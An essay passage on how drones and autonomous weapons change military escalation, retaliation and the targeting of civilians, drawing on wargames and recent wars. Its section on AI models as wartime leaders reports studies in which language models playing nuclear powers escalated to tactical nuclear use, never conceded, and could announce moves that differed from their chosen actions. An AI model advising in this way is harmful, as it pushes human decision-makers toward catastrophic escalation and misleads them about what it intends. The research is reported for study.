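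Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, treats the two incidents as examples of a general pattern. He argues that drones lead governments to use force more often, but that a crisis is less likely to escalate when a drone replaces a crewed aircraft. If the same is true of ground robots, countries with robot forces might clash more often without fighting bigger wars.

### Why a lost drone provokes less retaliation

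Governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, and prevention is less urgent when they have lost only a cheap machine. They also retaliate out of anger, which is weaker when nobody has died or been captured. A drone is also easier to disown. During the Cold War, the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost, even after communist governments displayed the wreckage. By contrast, when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States assembled a large force nearby, though it did not attack.

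*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the theory by randomly dividing 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

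None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. They suggested diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a higher state of alert or a show of force. A player on one of these teams joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. An army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

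If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three teams out of seven that chose strikes would all have been in the crewed group by chance only once in 35 times. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is. All the players were on the American side, no elected politicians took part, and Katunia could not respond to what the teams did.

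The crewed aircraft in the games also had people on board who died, so the stronger response could have been to their deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 US military officers, telling some that the pilot had been killed and others that the pilot had been rescued or captured. Even when the pilot survived, officers chose a stronger response than they did to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. They seem to have regarded shooting at a person as more serious in itself.

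Real incidents are harder to interpret. Russia could hardly retaliate for the loss of a drone that it denied owning, and the two countries were already quarrelling about Russian flights near the border when Turkey shot down the Russian jet. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But he had first approved air strikes, and said he cancelled them on learning that about 150 people might die.

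### More clashes, each less dangerous

If attacks on drones rarely bring retaliation, more countries will attack drones. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, an Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American plane flying nearby but had chosen not to. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing.

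Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) develops the theory at book length. Amer Alnajar's review summarises its thesis as "more but milder conflicts". In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian drone than an equally threatening crewed aircraft. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg studies one incident at a time and never works out whether more frequent but milder clashes add up to less violence.

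Whether drones make war more likely depends on how much they reduce the risk that an incident escalates and how much they increase the number of incidents. Suppose two rivals have four incidents with crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 5% chance of leading to war. The chance of war over the decade is about 19%. If drones cut the risk per incident to 1% but the number of incidents rises to 40, the chance of war rises to about 33%. With 20 incidents, it would be about 18%, nearly the same as with crewed aircraft. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

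Drone incidents can also escalate to involve crewed aircraft. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and bombed the base that had controlled it, and Syria then shot down an Israeli F-16. The pilot survived, but Israel reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences in response. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought with jets and missiles, then sent hundreds of drones at each other. The drones gave both governments options short of heavier attacks, which Lin-Greenberg calls new "rungs" on the escalation ladder. Within about two days, however, each side was firing missiles at the other's air bases. A ceasefire followed the same day.

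### When machines respond to machines

Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to decide that a drone was not worth a war. Autonomous weapons could take that time away. He studied remote-controlled aircraft, and told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy was an open question. Escalation between autonomous forces might go like this:

1. A drone on patrol misidentifies a ship's manoeuvre as an attack and fires.
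2. The ship's defences automatically destroy the drone and strike the place that launched it.
3. Software on the other side classifies that strike as the start of a larger attack and releases more drones.
4. Commanders learn of a battle already under way. Each can see that the enemy fired, but not that a machine made a mistake.

If each response takes five seconds and a commander needs two minutes to understand the first report, the machines can respond to each other 24 times before he acts. He could require a person to approve every shot, but then he risks losing his weapons to an enemy that does not wait. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American campaign group ARI, argues that this pressure turns human supervision into rubber-stamping.

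The first step has happened with an older weapon. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had very little time to check before they fired, killing both airmen. Britain was an ally and did not shoot back, but a rival might have.

There is little direct evidence for the remaining steps in this argument, because autonomous forces have not yet fought each other on any significant scale. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists the speed of autonomous weapons among the possible causes of unintended escalation, but says these arguments are largely untested. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that a report calling automated systems escalatory had no real cases to support it. It also cites the researcher Jonathan Panter's concern that when machines take over people's work, major errors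 can go undetected.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution wargame in which, as scripted, an AI-enabled defensive system sends a crisis between the United States and China out of control. Because the failure is scripted, researchers can use the game to study how people react to it, but not to estimate how likely it is.

### AI models as wartime leaders

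Other researchers have let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions. Armies are more likely to use these models as advisers than to put them inside drones. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the options those people see.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows in what share of its games each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

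| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the war games between AI models. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

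GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model facing defeat at the deadline had little to gain by holding back. Losing models sometimes reduced their attacks, but no model in any game chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, so nearly every game ended with one side defeating the other outright.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their AI players, in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, avoided war even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The escalation may therefore come from the goal that a game sets, not from the model. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let players write their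 own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they could not tell which difference from Payne's games mattered.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a larger test, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many versions of 76 crisis scenarios and asked for one decision at a time. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Most of these choices were threats, and the highest rate of actual use by any model was 1.9%.

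Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. A model with a 15% chance per turn of choosing a nuclear threat or strike would do so at least once in 91% of 15-turn games. But if its chance of using a nuclear weapon were 1.9% per turn, it would use one in only about 25% of those games, far less often than Payne's models did. Repetition can therefore explain why the models made nuclear threats in so many games, but not why they used nuclear weapons in so many. Some of the difference is probably because Payne's models faced opponents that fought back, in a game that somebody had to win.

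The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines how some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A government that tested its AI adviser once, in one language, could easily misjudge how the adviser would behave in a crisis.

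Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks (2026) that games played only by AI reveal little about a nuclear war run by people. The games reveal even less about autonomous drones, which do not reason about strategy. They are more useful as a warning against giving a model a goal and a deadline and then relying on it to stop at the right time.

### What a robot force reveals about resolve

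A government that sends 10,000 soldiers to defend an ally shows that it cares enough to risk their lives. If it sends 1,000 ground robots instead, it shows only that it thinks the ally is worth the price of the machines. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) argues that this makes robot wars less informative. Fighting normally helps end a war by showing each side how strong and determined the other is. When neither side risks much, both can go on believing the other will give up first.

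A muted response to a lost drone can have the same effect. Several of Lin-Greenberg's players worried that if they did nothing, the enemy would doubt American resolve and attack again, perhaps hitting a crewed aircraft. One drone team threatened to use force after any further attack. An enemy that has shot down five drones without consequences may not believe such a threat, and that misjudgment can escalate a crisis that had stayed small because nobody retaliated.

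Zegart's argument that cheap wars make threats more convincing need not contradict Gartzke's, because the two concern different threats. An enemy can easily believe that a country will keep sending robots for years, but has less reason to believe that the country will send soldiers if the robots fail.

Automation can also signal resolve by making it impossible to back down. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system will carry them out, because a frightened leader cannot stop it. The leader would also be unable to stop the system if it had made a mistake.

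### Where an enemy strikes when it cannot kill soldiers

A weaker side often wins a war by killing more of the stronger side's soldiers than the stakes justify. Gartzke's main example is the American withdrawal from Somalia after the battle in Mogadishu. If the United States had sent only robots, the militia could have destroyed them all without putting comparable pressure on President Clinton.

Gartzke thinks some governments facing a robot force will concede, particularly over issues they consider minor. He expects those that care enough to fight on to attack people and assets the robots do not protect, such as leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually civilians. This could bring the war to a country that had built robots to keep its people out of danger.

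The machines' operators are an obvious target. American crews have flown drones over Asia and Africa from bases in Nevada, where an attack on them would be an attack on the United States itself. In Ukraine many operators sit in cellars a few kilometres from the front, and Russia has a specialised drone unit, Rubikon, which hunts them. Operators are lawful military targets, as are weapons factories, but civilians may work at these sites or live next door.

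If a losing country with nuclear weapons has no robots left and few trained soldiers, little can stop the enemy's machines from reaching its capital, so it may threaten nuclear use earlier than a country with a large army would. A nuclear explosion over robots on empty land might also kill very few people while its electromagnetic pulse disabled many machines. A desperate leader could therefore persuade himself that it was hardly a nuclear attack, but the enemy might still see it as one.

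So far, drone attacks have not led to nuclear use, even when they hit nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine lists attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces as a possible reason for nuclear use, but Russia responded with further conventional missile and drone strikes. However, Ukraine destroyed only part of one branch of those forces and was not about to defeat Russia, so the case is weak evidence of what a government would do if it faced conquest.

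### When both sides have robots

If one country's robot army destroys another's, the winner can take whatever its machines can hold. For anything else, such as a change of policy or recognition of a new border, it still needs the loser to agree. In his slides *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke calls a dispute that stays between machines a limited war, which the side with the better robots wins, but the war stays limited only if the loser accepts the result.

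The loser may prefer to build more robots. A country that lost 1,000 robots a day at $24,000 each would spend about $8.8 billion a year on replacements, or about 0.4% of national income for a $2 trillion economy. In early 2026, Russia lost roughly 1,000 soldiers a day, more than it recruited. A country could therefore continue a robot war long after it would have run short of human soldiers, if its factories and supplies of parts survived.

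For that reason, Gartzke expects the winner to attack factories next. If the loser still refuses to concede, the winner will be tempted to attack civilians. He compares this with the Second World War, when Britain and the United States built bombers partly to avoid another war in the trenches. Bomber crews could not hit factories accurately enough, and the Allies gradually accepted the mass killing of civilians. Modern weapons are far more accurate, but that does not help if destroying the target fails to change the enemy's mind.

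One objection is that attacks on civilians often fail too. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape found that bombing civilians rarely made governments concede, and that attacks that ruined their military plans worked better. Gartzke treats the atomic bombs as decisive in Japan's surrender, but the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan in the same week, and historians still argue about which mattered more. Governments might therefore attack civilians, as Gartzke predicts, without bringing the war closer to an end.

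Fear of reprisals might also keep both sides from attacking cities. Gartzke allows for such restraint, suggesting that robot forces could become like the battle fleets of the First World War, which were so valuable that admirals rarely risked them. Cheap robots seem less likely than expensive ones to be held back in this way.

### Attacks on civilians in recent wars

No war has yet been fought between robot forces, but in several wars one side has exposed few of its own people. The war in Yemen is among the closest to Gartzke's prediction. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates carried out more than 25,000 air raids there between 2015 and 2022 and relied heavily on local forces on the ground. Their opponents, the Houthis, could rarely reach the pilots. They fired missiles and drones at Saudi cities, airports and oil facilities, and in January 2022 they killed three civilians in Abu Dhabi.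 A truce began that April, a week after the Houthis set fire to an oil depot in Jeddah.

The coalition, which had the aircraft, also attacked civilians. Bales and Mutschler, in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, report that over a third of its raids hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats and water plants. They argue that the coalition wanted to make life unbearable in Houthi-controlled areas. Gartzke would attribute this to the difficulty of coercing a determined enemy from a distance, but Bales and Mutschler attribute it to autocracy, because autocrats do not have to answer to voters, courts or a free press for the suffering they cause.

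Their evidence from Yemen partly supports their theory. The Saudi and Emirati air forces kept more narrowly to military targets in Syria, where the United States controlled operations, than they did in Yemen. But this difference shows the influence of a powerful ally as much as of democracy. Israel's war in Gaza is harder to explain with the theory, because Israel holds competitive elections. They attribute the great harm to civilians there partly to the erosion of Israeli democracy, but the theory becomes difficult to disprove if every democracy that kills many civilians counts as an eroding one. It also does not easily explain the British and American bombing of the 1940s.

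Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power stations do not fit Gartzke's explanation well either. Russia began its large campaign against the grid in October 2022, when Ukraine had very few ground robots and Russian troops had plenty of Ukrainian soldiers to shoot at, so a shortage of human targets was clearly not the reason. But both countries have attacked the industry that supplies the other's machines. In April 2024 Ukrainian drones flew more than 1,000 kilometres to a Russian industrial zone that makes Shahed drones, and one hit a hostel and injured people living there.

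Armies attacked civilians in cities long before they had robots. Gartzke claims only that robots will make such attacks more attractive by removing other targets. The war in Yemen is consistent with that, but the Houthis might have attacked Saudi cities even if a large Saudi army had invaded.

### How one-sided wars have ended

NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 is the best evidence that one side can win a war without losing soldiers in battle. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and suffered no combat deaths. Serbian forces could not reach NATO's soldiers, but they drove more than 800,000 Kosovo Albanians from their homes, though the expulsions had begun before the bombing. By the time the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, withdrew his troops, NATO was bombing power stations and bridges and discussing a ground invasion, and Russia had stopped backing him. He may have conceded because he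 expected worse, which is how Gartzke thinks coercion has to work.

In 1991, Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, refused to withdraw his army from Kuwait during more than five weeks of air attacks. American and allied ground forces then drove it out in about 100 hours. The coalition no longer needed his consent once it could take the territory itself.

The same was true in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Azerbaijan and ethnic Armenian forces fought over in 2020. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed a large share of the Armenian side's tanks and air defences, and Armenian missiles killed civilians in the Azerbaijani city of Ganja. The drones made victory possible, but Azerbaijan still needed infantry to capture Shusha, a town overlooking the regional capital. Just after the town fell, 44 days into the war, Armenia accepted a ceasefire that gave up much of the region. Azerbaijan lost nearly 3,000 soldiers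 in the war.

When the stronger side is unwilling to send soldiers, its wars can continue without a result. Defence in Depth's *Remote Killing and Victory in War* (2015) predicted that remote wars would be more frequent and harder to resolve for this reason. The American drone campaign in Pakistan lasted well over a decade and never forced the militants to surrender.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran has followed a similar course. Iran killed few American troops but pressured American voters by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Gartzke's list of alternative targets includes little about trade, but the weaker side can hurt a rich country by blocking its trade without killing anyone. The United States had far better weapons and few soldiers in danger, but it had still not ended the war by November.
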